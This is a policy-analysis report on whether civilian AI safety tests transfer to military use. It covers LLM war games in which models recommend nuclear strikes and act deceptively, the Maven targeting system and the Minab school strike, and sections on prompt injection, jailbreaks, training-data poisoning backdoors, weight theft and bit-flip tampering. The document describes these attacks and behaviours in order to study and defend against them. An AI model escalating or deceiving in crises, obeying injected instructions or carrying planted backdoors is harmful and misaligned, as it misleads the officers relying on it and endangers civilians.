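The benefits of civilian safety training carry over to crisis decisions to some extent. The best evidence is that GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, chose nuclear actions more than 30 times as often as any of the safety-trained models in the neutral games. GPT-4-Base also lacked training in following instructions, so safety training can't explain the whole gap.

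Among the safety-trained models, caution in civilian use is a poor guide to behavior in simulated crises. The chat version of Llama 2 refused almost every harmful request in the test by Qi and colleagues. In Rivera's games, which may have used a different size of the model, it had the highest share of violent actions of the four safety-trained models in all three opening situations. The contrast is even clearer for GPT-5.2, which refused nearly all of the Army veterans' questions but crossed the nuclear threshold in Payne's games every time it had a deadline. A model can refuse to tell a soldier where to look for tripwires and still recommend a nuclear strike, because refusal training teaches it to react to what a request asks for, and a request for a strategy may contain nothing forbidden.

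Payne suspects, but can't prove from outside OpenAI, that training on human feedback explains GPT-5.2's restraint in the games without deadlines. If he is right, a civilian test without deadlines would show that restraint but not how it weakens under a deadline. GPT-5.2 kept some restraint even in the games with deadlines. It tried to limit its strikes to military targets and never itself chose all-out nuclear war.

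### Do the games predict advice to real staff?

The rates measured in these games almost certainly don't carry over to real crises. The models make the decisions in the games, whereas an adviser would usually offer several options to people who can reject them, provided they still check its advice. The games also involve no real deaths and offer a nuclear strike as an option on every turn, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and warn against reading it as a forecast of how such systems would act in general.

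However, some features that critics call artificial are normal in military work. League and Dawson's models escalated once one side had an objective, and a military staff always has an objective. Real crises have deadlines too, and officers commonly choose from a prepared list of options. The games are therefore useful for finding conditions that make advice more dangerous, though they can't show how often models would give dangerous advice.

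Evidence is missing on how the models affect the people they advise. A better experiment would give some teams of officers a model to consult and others none, then compare their decisions. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) argues for experimental war games of this general kind to study how decision-support AI could change a nuclear crisis. The players would still know it was a game, but the comparison would show whether the model made them more aggressive.

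Results from the games could also matter to civilian customers. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) argues that deception and a willingness to take more risk under pressure matter in any high-stakes use. A company that lets a model negotiate contracts should probably test it in negotiations that are going badly as a deadline approaches. But the company shouldn't apply the game's percentages to its own use, because Payne's game invited deception by asking for a public announcement and a separate private action.

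### What a developer could claim from civilian tests

A developer with results only from civilian tests could say that its model rarely helps people who ask for dangerous information, and that safety training has made other models less likely to use nuclear weapons in war games. Civilian tests don't measure whether the model gives restrained advice in a crisis, or whether its advice stays the same when the deadline, the objective or the country changes, so the developer couldn't claim either.

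Cost does not justify leaving the gap. skyresearch estimates that the model fees for all of Payne's games came to less than $30. At that rate, 300 games would cost about $400, although experiments with real officers would cost far more. The tests should use the same instructions and documents that the staff will give the model, repeat each scenario many times, and vary the deadline and the objective separately.

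A US Senate bill would require large AI contractors to report "concerning" model behaviour to the Pentagon within seven days of discovering that it is material (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The rule would help only if developers look for escalation, because a model that recommends an air strike when an officer asks for options hasn't evaded any safeguard or done anything a civilian monitor would flag.

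## Target selection in the 2026 Iran war

AI had a smaller part in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 than in Payne's war games, where the models made the decisions themselves. In Iran, it was used inside software that helps officers choose targets. O'Connor reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of this software. One of the targets was a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab, where the strike killed about 120 children.

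If the press accounts are right, a model could have correctly handled everything it was given and the missiles would still have hit the school. Tests of a model's answers can't reveal this kind of hazard, because it comes from the data, the software around the model and the speed at which people worked.

### The Maven system

The software is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines intelligence from many sources, then identifies possible targets and ranks them by priority. A five-year contract from 2024 extended it to thousands of users at five of the commands that run US operations, according to Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*. One of these commands is Central Command (Centcom), which is responsible for the Middle East.

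Maven contains more than one kind of AI. An older part recognises objects in images. Airwars recounts that Centcom's technology chief said this part had helped to find targets for a night of strikes in February 2024, when US forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Pentagon data published that year and cited by Military Times put its accuracy at about 60%, against 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are old, and they measure image recognition. Test results for image recognition are little evidence of how well a language model performs, and vice versa.

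The language model Claude was a later addition to Maven. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, describes it as an additional "reasoning layer" within the system. That phrase could mean anything from summarising reports to proposing targets. The Decoder makes the stronger claim that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

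Senior commanders approve the strikes. Centcom keeps a list of fixed targets that the military has compiled over decades and that its lawyers examine, according to the former commanders interviewed for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Reviewers check the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

Centcom's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, says AI does in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Speed can improve safety. Brennan reports that AI cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, and a crew flying towards a missile battery needs the minutes saved. The case for speed is much weaker when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years.

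### What is known about Minab

The school building was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers were removed, and the school got its own entrances. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as military in 2026, and Centcom officers used the agency's records to produce the coordinates for the strike.

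An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but the analyst's remarks went into a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the strike's planners never received them. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps. Bloomberg reported these details, which Torpey summarises in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026).

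The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) demanded the full, unredacted report in July, and officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for months. It was still unpublished on 26 November, so public knowledge of the causes comes largely from unnamed people describing an investigation that nobody outside government can check.

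The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump at first blamed Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact and found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168.

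### Competing explanations

Officials who spoke to Bloomberg described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and too much trust in Maven. The Minab site went into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected the software to flag outdated records or contradictions, though it isn't clear why.

CNN's sources, by contrast, said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). KEYT, which carried CNN's reporting, attributes the decision to senior commanders.

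These two accounts are usually quoted together, but they describe opposite failures. In one, people trusted the software to do a check that it didn't do, and in the other, they overrode its warning. Both could be true if the alerts appeared in one program while the users who relied on Maven were looking at another, or if the commanders and the analysts made different mistakes. The difference affects the remedy, because adding warnings doesn't stop commanders from dismissing them.

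Palantir says that there is no evidence its software was at fault and that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts confirmed to Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for data quality. This is a fair answer about contractual responsibility but a less satisfying safety argument, because some users evidently believed Maven was doing a job that Palantir says was never Palantir's.

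According to Semafor, AI was mostly not to blame, because a fixed military site would have been on Centcom's list long before the war, and the military uses AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Claude suggested 1,000 targets, unless "suggested" means picking or ranking sites already on a list.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). It is believable that he didn't know, since Anthropic can't see what users ask Claude on classified networks. Claude may not have been the only language model involved in the war. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government has admitted in a federal lawsuit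 that it used Grok to enable strikes on Iran.

Nobody has publicly established that any language model handled the Minab record, let alone that one made a mistake with it. Anthropic therefore can't learn from the strike if Claude contributed to it, nor can it count that day's other targets as evidence that Claude works. By the year after the Ariane 5 and Patriot failures, engineers elsewhere could read what had gone wrong.

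### From an old record to a strike

The chain of events begins with a database entry about ten years out of date. In civilian tests, a model is usually given a document that is assumed to be true, so these tests provide no evidence about whether this entry was right. Only an audit of the agency's records could provide that. Some civilian tests check whether a model notices that two sources disagree. These would be relevant only if both sources reached the model, and the analyst's remarks were in a separate system.

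The move to a classified network may have removed a check on outdated information. A public chatbot with web search could have looked up the site and found the school's web page. The same model on a network cut off from the internet can't do this unless someone copies the data onto that network. If a developer measured how often its chatbot catches outdated facts with search switched on, the result wouldn't hold for the military customer.

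Civilian evidence is most useful for the next step, the machine summary, if there was one. Developers often test whether summaries omit or invent facts, and a model that invents facts for a law firm will probably do so for an intelligence agency. Torpey mentions a special operations analyst whose chatbot wrongly reported that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran, and US forces nearly boarded the ship. Any published rate of invented facts should have led the analyst to check the claim.

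At Minab, however, a faithful summary of the record would have described the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and earned full marks. Including the date when someone last verified the record would have helped, but a test that scores only the main facts wouldn't penalise a model for omitting it.

Then Maven ranks the candidates. A high rank reflects how much a target would matter if its record were correct, but an officer can easily read it as a sign that the record is correct. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to produce as many high-value targets as possible. The closest civilian evidence concerns calibration, meaning whether a model that reports 90% confidence is right nine times in ten. Good calibration on exam questions is weak evidence of good calibration on intelligence records, and it doesn't help if the list shows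 only ranks and not the model's confidence.

The review was hurried. Officials told Bloomberg that the time spent on target lists fell from hours to minutes and that the pace of the opening attack left less time for extra confirmations. Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm had also shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team in the department looked at the Minab site before the launch. No test of Claude on its own could measure the effect of those cuts. A hospital's evidence that its pharmacists catch bad doses is also irrelevant, because it describes different people who do different work and have more time.

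The strike that followed could not be undone. In many civilian uses of a model, mistakes can be corrected afterwards, and the evidence for the safety of those uses often implicitly depends on this. For example, a customer who gets the wrong refund can complain and get the money. In targeting, checks made after a strike can only protect other buildings. Larry Lewis, who advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

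Palantir has since added such a feature, which re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. It has reportedly caught some anomalies, but nobody can tell how well it works without knowing how many it missed. Users now have reason to expect Maven to catch stale records, so they may check less carefully.

### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested it in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw a quick series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one was marked and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave advice, which was in fact random, and participants could change their decisions.

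When the robot's answer differed from theirs, people usually reversed their decision. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time and their final answers about 50%, no better than chance. The researchers had warned them that the robot could be wrong and had shown them pictures of what drone strikes do to civilians.

The participants weren't trained officers, and their memory of a picture seen for less than a second gave them little reason to stick with their first answer. An analyst with a file and a satellite image has more evidence. But the participants had the advantage of deciding for themselves before they heard the advice, whereas a reviewer who opens a ranked list sees the machine's answer first.

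Horowitz and Kahn ran a larger experiment for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-reliance, which levelled off among people who knew a lot. The participants were also members of the public, but if the pattern holds for soldiers, a short training course could increase over-reliance.

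Neither experiment reproduces what reportedly happened at Minab, where some users seem to have relied on a check that didn't exist. That mistake is more a misunderstanding of the software than deference to its advice. Deference is harder to train away, but telling users plainly what Maven did not check might have corrected the misunderstanding with almost no effort.

Over-reliance on AI does not explain every such disaster. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor notes that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel, at a time when there was little or no AI.

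### A thousand decisions a day

Suppose that a headquarters makes 1,000 targeting decisions a day and that 1% of them contain an error that nobody detects. That is ten wrong targets a day. The number depends on how often the system is wrong and on how many of its errors the reviewers catch, as these invented figures show:

| Wrong targets among 1,000 recommended | Share that reviewers catch | Wrong targets struck |
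|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 10 |
| 50 | 40% | 30 |
| 25 | 40% | 15 |
| 25 | 80% | 5 |

A developer could halve the model's errors from 50 to 25, and more errors could still get past reviewers if the faster pace also halved the share they catch. The developer's tests measure only the model's errors. The number of strikes matters too, since a 1% error rate across the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in the first 38 days would mean 130 errors.

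Pace affects the middle column because it determines how long reviewers have for each target. Ten teams working around the clock for a day have about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, or nearly two and a half hours for each of 100. Many of the first day's targets were probably on the list before the war, so Centcom's reviewers had more time than the 24 hours in which the strikes were carried out.

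More time doesn't help with every error, though. If a pharmacist checks a dose against a record that lists the patient's old weight, the dose will look right however long the pharmacist takes. Similarly, a reviewer who checked the Minab target against the database it came from would have found that they matched. Catching that mistake required a different source, such as a recent image or a map.

A military could measure the middle column directly by planting false entries in its target lists during exercises and counting how many the reviewers find. Airports test X-ray screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into scans of real bags. If reviewers found all of 50 planted errors, the test would show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than about 6% of errors of that kind at that pace. If the headquarters doubled the pace, it would have to run the test again, even with the same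 model.

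## An opponent who chooses the inputs

No public account suggests that anyone planted the outdated record behind the Minab strike. But an enemy who learned what misleads a model could plant such material. An army has to expect such an enemy in normal use, and the model's failure rate will then depend partly on the inputs that enemy chooses.

### One failure in a million

Suppose a headquarters uses a model to summarise documents, and one ordinary document in a million contains a phrase that makes the model leave out a warning. At 10,000 documents a day, this happens about once every 100 days. Then an enemy discovers the phrase and puts it in every document that he expects the headquarters to capture or intercept. If his documents make up 1% of what the model reads, its failure rate rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, even though the model hasn't changed and the original measurement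 was correct.

An average-case claim is about how often a model fails on typical inputs, while a worst-case claim is about how badly it can fail on any input an opponent could supply. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that mainstream AI tests report average performance, whereas nuclear regulators demand several layers of protection rather than judging a plant by its expected outcome.

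Developers can partly predict rare failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a bad answer, then used the highest of these probabilities to forecast failures across up to a thousand times as many prompts. This helps a developer about to release a chatbot to the public. But *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that such forecasts can go wrong when real use contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, and an opponent looks for that kind of input.

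An opponent can also try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how often strong attacks got through the model's safeguards in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The last column below shows what would have happened if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
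|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The single-attempt figure greatly understates the danger from an attacker who can keep trying. Scaling it up by simple multiplication gives too high an estimate, probably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. A safety case therefore has to state how many attempts it assumes the opponent gets, and testers have to measure the risk over that many attempts.

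The figures also depend on what the model is connected to. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 failed when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When it controlled a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% over 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered that chance to 57.1%. An army that relied only on the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the same model operate its planning software through the screen.

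The best evidence on the gap between average and worst case comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against hostile prompts. Most had let through almost no attacks in their inventors' tests, which typically used a fixed list of known attacks or a weak automated search. The researchers instead adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated methods and a contest with more than 500 people. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

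These attackers had plenty of computing power and could see whether an attempt had worked, which an enemy outside a classified network usually can't. Even so, the result shows that a filter that stops every attack on last year's list won't necessarily stop attacks in general, though people often assume it will.

Civilian customers have opponents too, such as fraudsters who attack a bank's assistant. But fraudsters want money soon, and their attacks usually lead to complaints. A state can find a weakness and secretly save it for the first day of a war. Until then, the weakness won't show up in the model's record from either civilian or military use.

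### Corrupted training data

The first point of attack is the training data. Developers collect much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can try to plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many planted documents it takes to make a model respond to a hidden trigger. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and several universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents into the training data. These documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared.

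Planting 100 documents in the training data wasn't enough to corrupt the models, but 250 worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the planted text was 0.00016% of the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to corrupt.

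The gibberish would do little damage. Even the largest of these models is small by commercial standards, so the figure of 250 may not hold for the models that the Pentagon uses. Further training on clean data also slowly weakened a similar backdoor. However, when the team fine-tuned a finished Llama model on corrupted examples, the model still refused harmful requests but complied when the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of corrupted examples.

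A backdoor of this kind undermines the transfer of a safety argument more than an ordinary fault does. The civilian and military versions of a model share most of their training data, so both could inherit the backdoor. If the trigger were a term found only in military reports, a billion civilian conversations could take place without activating it. The hidden backdoors that Emil Michael warned about are therefore a real possibility.

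The last stage of training is easier to protect. A contractor may fine-tune a military version on a few thousand reports, and people can read that many and record where each one came from, which nobody can do for the whole web.

### Hostile text in documents

An enemy who can't alter the training data can still write text the model will read. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email, file or web page, and a model that was only supposed to read the text follows them, possibly without the user ever noticing.

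*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest that measured this vulnerability. In its 41 scenarios, a model worked as an agent, for example sorting emails, fixing code or operating a website. The attacker controlled one piece of the material the model worked with and had to make the model do something harmful, usually without any sign of it in the final answer. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make an assistant mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of its summary. If a military assistant were made to leave out a report in the same way, its summary would look just as normal.

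464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are averages over all attempts, including unskilled ones. At least one attempt succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. These scenario counts are more relevant than the averages to a commander worried about one well-prepared attack.

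Attacks were easier in the contest than they would be in war, because participants could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks made in a single step. An enemy usually won't know what a staff officer has asked the model to do, but may know what kinds of documents an intelligence staff collects, because much of the staff's job is collecting the enemy's documents. Unlike a company, which can tell its assistant to distrust email from strangers, an intelligence agency has to keep reading what the other side writes.

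Attacks succeeded more often in an earlier contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 1.8 million attack attempts by almost 2,000 people against 22 models. Attacks hidden in data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. A test that covers only what users type would miss the more successful kind of attack.

All of these models are now old, and newer ones do better. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an outside benchmark of such attacks. But an army can't tell from a comparison between models how long Mythos 5.1 would withstand a determined opponent.

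### Theft and tampering

An opponent can also steal the model's weights. He can then run his own copy and test attacks on it for as long as he likes, without an account the developer could suspend or logs anyone else could read.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. That is mildly reassuring, but a competent thief would keep the theft secret. The report adds that security varies between companies and may not stop sophisticated attackers, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks protecting weights from top-tier opponents among the hardest problems in AI security. The size of the weights is one obstacle, because a thief has to move an enormous file out of a data centre unnoticed. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that compression makes this easier, but assumes the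 attacker already has access to the server.

Military use adds the risk of capture, since an enemy who captures a drone also gets any model installed on it. OpenAI avoids this risk by refusing to install its Pentagon models on edge devices. But even excellent security on a classified network doesn't help much if someone can steal a nearly identical civilian copy of the model.

Tampering requires far less data than theft. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, searched the weights of Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma models for the most damaging single bit, the smallest unit of computer memory. They kept the altered number within the normal range for its part of the model so it wouldn't stand out. Changing that one bit, out of billions, pushed accuracy below random guessing on exam questions and on a test of judging the tone of sentences.

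Users would soon notice if an attack made a model useless. *TFL* (2026) presents a more worrying attack, which changes a model's answers to selected prompts while leaving unrelated answers largely intact, so a short test after installation could easily miss it. The developer can give the customer a digital fingerprint of the weights, which would reveal any change to the stored file. But these attacks alter the copy in the computer's working memory, so the customer also has to check the model while it is running.

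Both studies are about what an attacker could do after reaching the hardware. The relevant civilian evidence is therefore about ordinary computer security, and it includes the cloud approvals that the Pentagon already reuses.

### What an opponent can learn from the public version

Knowledge of a weakness carries over between commercial Claude and Claude Gov more easily than evidence of safety does. A safety claim covers every input the model may receive, so it can fail when anything about those inputs changes. An attacker who finds a single prompt that defeats commercial Claude can try it on Claude Gov without first arguing that it will work, and he loses little if it fails.

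Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested how well weaknesses survive fine-tuning. They created jailbreaks, prompts that make a model ignore its safety training, for several openly released models. They tried these prompts on five fine-tuned versions of each model, without using any feedback from those versions. Prompts created on the original model worked significantly better on its fine-tuned versions than prompts created on unrelated models did.

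This is close to the position of EdgeRunner's military version of gpt-oss-20b, because anyone can download the original. The same is true of ChatBIT, whose opponents can study the Llama model that researchers built it from. Claude Gov's position is less similar, because the public can send prompts to commercial Claude but can't inspect its weights, whereas Tan and colleagues' attackers could inspect weights. For models like Claude Gov, the evidence is indirect. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that models from the same developer tend to have similar weak points, and a military version is more closely related to its original than most such models are to each other.

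An attack developed against one company's model can even work on another's. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from their contest on the other models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the toughest target, worked on the others between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest, never worked on Opus 4.5. The danger therefore depends on which model an opponent practises on. An opponent who can practise on the toughest public model is well prepared to attack a weaker military one.

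Capable opponents have already practiced this. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a hacking operation, detected in September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, that used a commercial AI coding agent. The operators got the agent to carry out the work by presenting it as defensive security testing.

An attacker also doesn't need to be a state to get past public safeguards. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes covert tests in spring 2026 in which US government auditors obtained feasible attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The safeguards activated every time, but the auditors always got around them with common techniques, in less than 12 hours per platform. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found general-purpose jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but Computer Weekly reports that the time its experts needed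 to find one rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

Most of these jailbreaks would be of limited use against an army, because an enemy can't type into its classified chat window and would have to get them in through a document or an insider. A prompt that gets a public chatbot to explain a bomb also wouldn't help him with a military model, which may already be allowed to explain bombs. The weaknesses that matter most are those that make a model follow instructions in text it was only meant to treat as information.

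### The argument for separate military models

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that militaries may need to keep their AI separate from commercial foundation models. The argument begins with traceability, which means recording where every part of a system came from. Military and safety-critical systems normally require it so that a buyer can tell whether anyone has compromised a component. A commercial model can't meet this requirement, because its developer trained it on web text of unknown origin and on ratings from many workers whom the military never vetted. Anyone who wrote the text or supplied the ratings could introduce a fault on purpose.

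They add that attackers can always construct prompts that work across all existing foundation models, and so could also bypass military fine-tuning or extra guardrails. Their other reason is that commercial models learn from ordinary people's personal data, which an enemy with access to the same models might use for surveillance or targeting.

Souly and colleagues strengthened the argument about traceability a year later by showing how few documents an attacker may need. The claim about attacks is too strong, because many attacks in Dziemian's contest failed against the more resistant models. But Khlaaf and colleagues' argument would hold even if only one attack worked.

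When they wrote, they could quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and weren't recommended for operational use. The Pentagon has since taken the opposite approach. The AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf and Myers West work, goes further than separation and sees a strong case for a moratorium on military AI until there is evidence that it is safe for its intended use.

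Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that a military-only model would still make mistakes, and that an opponent who could observe its outputs might still extract its data. A general assistant's abilities come from training on a huge quantity of text, and no military has a vetted collection of that size. If the military model were also trained on text from the web, it would carry the same risk of corrupted data as the general assistant. Khlaaf and colleagues recommend only that governments assess whether a military can build such models without commercial sources, and whether those models would be more accurate.

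### The argument for a shared model

The case against separation starts with how many people attack public models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 19 public contests and 8.5 million conversations in which people or programs played the attacker. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes for the latest series. Dziemian's contest has become a regular event. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, several AI companies are jointly paying for a public bounty on the same kind of attack.

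A secret model would have no test comparable to Dziemian's contest, which drew 272,000 attempts. Ten cleared testers, each making 50 attempts a day, would need about a year and a half to match that number. Automated attackers could make up some of the difference, but in 2025 Nasr and colleagues still considered people the most effective source of new attacks.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a bigger collection of attacks may be one attack repeated, and reports that training on more of them left agents easier to hijack. In Dziemian's contest, one participant's template accounted for 63 nearly identical attacks, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Testers therefore have reason to count different kinds of attack instead of attempts. The template's success also favours open contests, because nobody could have known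 in advance which of the 464 participants to hire.

Public testing helps an army only if the fixes reach it. Dziemian and colleagues gave each company the attacks on its own models and gave the full set to the British and US government institutes, so the US government already has a list of inputs to try. Developers can fix a flaw by retraining the model or by adding a filter to their own service. A military customer gets the retrained model with its next version, perhaps weeks later, and opponents can use the weakness until then. It may never get the filter. Claude Gov's real-time safeguard can't intervene, so a better filter on the commercial service doesn't protect Claude Gov.

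A classified network limits the opponent's attempts and hides the results from him, which is an advantage over a public service. But the network would protect a separate military model equally well, so this advantage doesn't settle whether civilian and military uses should share one model.

For a general assistant, the shared model seems the better choice, provided that fixes arrive quickly. A separate model would lose most of the testing and might keep most of the weaknesses. The case for sharing is weaker for a narrow job such as recognising vehicles in images. A much smaller model can do that job, a military can trace where its training images came from, and civilian users do little testing of that task anyway.

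### Civilian security evidence worth keeping

A developer's collection of successful attacks is the most useful thing it can give the department, which can run them against its own version within days. Any attack that works proves that this version has the weakness too. If none works, the department has learned only that these attacks fail, and it should then let testers adapt them, as Nasr and colleagues did.

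Comparisons between models are the next most useful. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to attack both in the contest and when the researchers reran other people's attacks, so the ranking didn't depend on a single way of measuring. A buyer could reasonably use it to choose which supplier to test first. The 0.5% figure should not be carried over, because it reflects what 464 contestants did for the prizes on offer. Results that state the effort needed, such as AISI's hours of expert work, carry over better than a bare percentage, because the department can ask whether its opponents would spend that long, and many would.

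Some protections, such as giving a model read-only access to captured documents, hold whatever the opponent writes. Dziemian and colleagues call for defences of this kind, which restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text away from its controls. An engineer can verify such a restriction by inspecting the software, and the finding carries over to any customer who keeps the same connections. The restriction doesn't stop an officer from believing a summary that a hostile document has corrupted.

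## How much risk is acceptable in civilian and in military use

A test result can apply equally to two customers but give only one of them enough evidence. Suppose a model copies map coordinates out of messages, and testers have checked 3,000 messages without finding a mistake. This supports a claim that the model gets fewer than one in 1,000 wrong. That is enough for a courier company that accepts one wrong address in 500. An artillery battery that accepts no more than one wrong coordinate in 100,000 would need about 100 times as many checks without a mistake, even if its messages are just like the courier's.

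Military users accept more risk than civilian ones in some cases and less in others. A civil regulator would ground a delivery drone that crashed on one flight in 50, because it would come down among houses. A commander sending blood to a cut-off unit might accept that rate, because the ground below is empty and the wounded will die without the blood. But American designers of nuclear weapons work to a limit of one accidental nuclear explosion in a billion weapon lifetimes under normal conditions. The comparable limit for a failure that would destroy an airliner is one in a billion flight hours. Since an airliner flies for tens of thousands of hours, the nuclear limit is tens of thousands of times stricter over a lifetime.

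If a developer tells a new customer only that its model "passed", that result depends on the first customer's threshold for acceptable risk. The number of trials, the number of failures and the test conditions are much more useful, because the new customer can judge them against its own threshold.

### Reasonably practicable risk and integrity levels

British law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, a standard engineers call ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). An employer has to add a safeguard unless the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Also, the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace regulator, normally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable. It rarely asks for further reductions when the risk is below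 about 1 in a million.

Whether a safeguard is practicable depends on where it is used. A pharmacist's check that takes two minutes per patient is an obvious safeguard on a hospital ward. If 20 casualties arrive together at a field station, the same check takes 40 minutes, and somebody may bleed to death in that time. The medics may be right to skip it, but the hospital can't use their reasoning to drop its own check.

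Safety integrity levels turn an accepted risk into a requirement for one protective function. The electronic safety standard IEC 61508 has four of them. For a function needed no more than once a year, level 2 allows between 1 failure in 1,000 uses and 1 in 100, and level 3 allows between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Suppose, using invented rates, that the hospital and the army both accept one lethal dose getting past the dosing system's hard upper limit in 2,000 years. In the hospital, pharmacists catch most errors, so a lethal dose reaches the limit only once in ten years. The limit may then fail one time in 200, which is level 2. The army has no pharmacist, so a lethal dose reaches the limit every year. To meet the same accepted risk, the army needs a more reliable limit that fails only one time in 2,000, which is level 3.

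### The Pentagon's risk matrix

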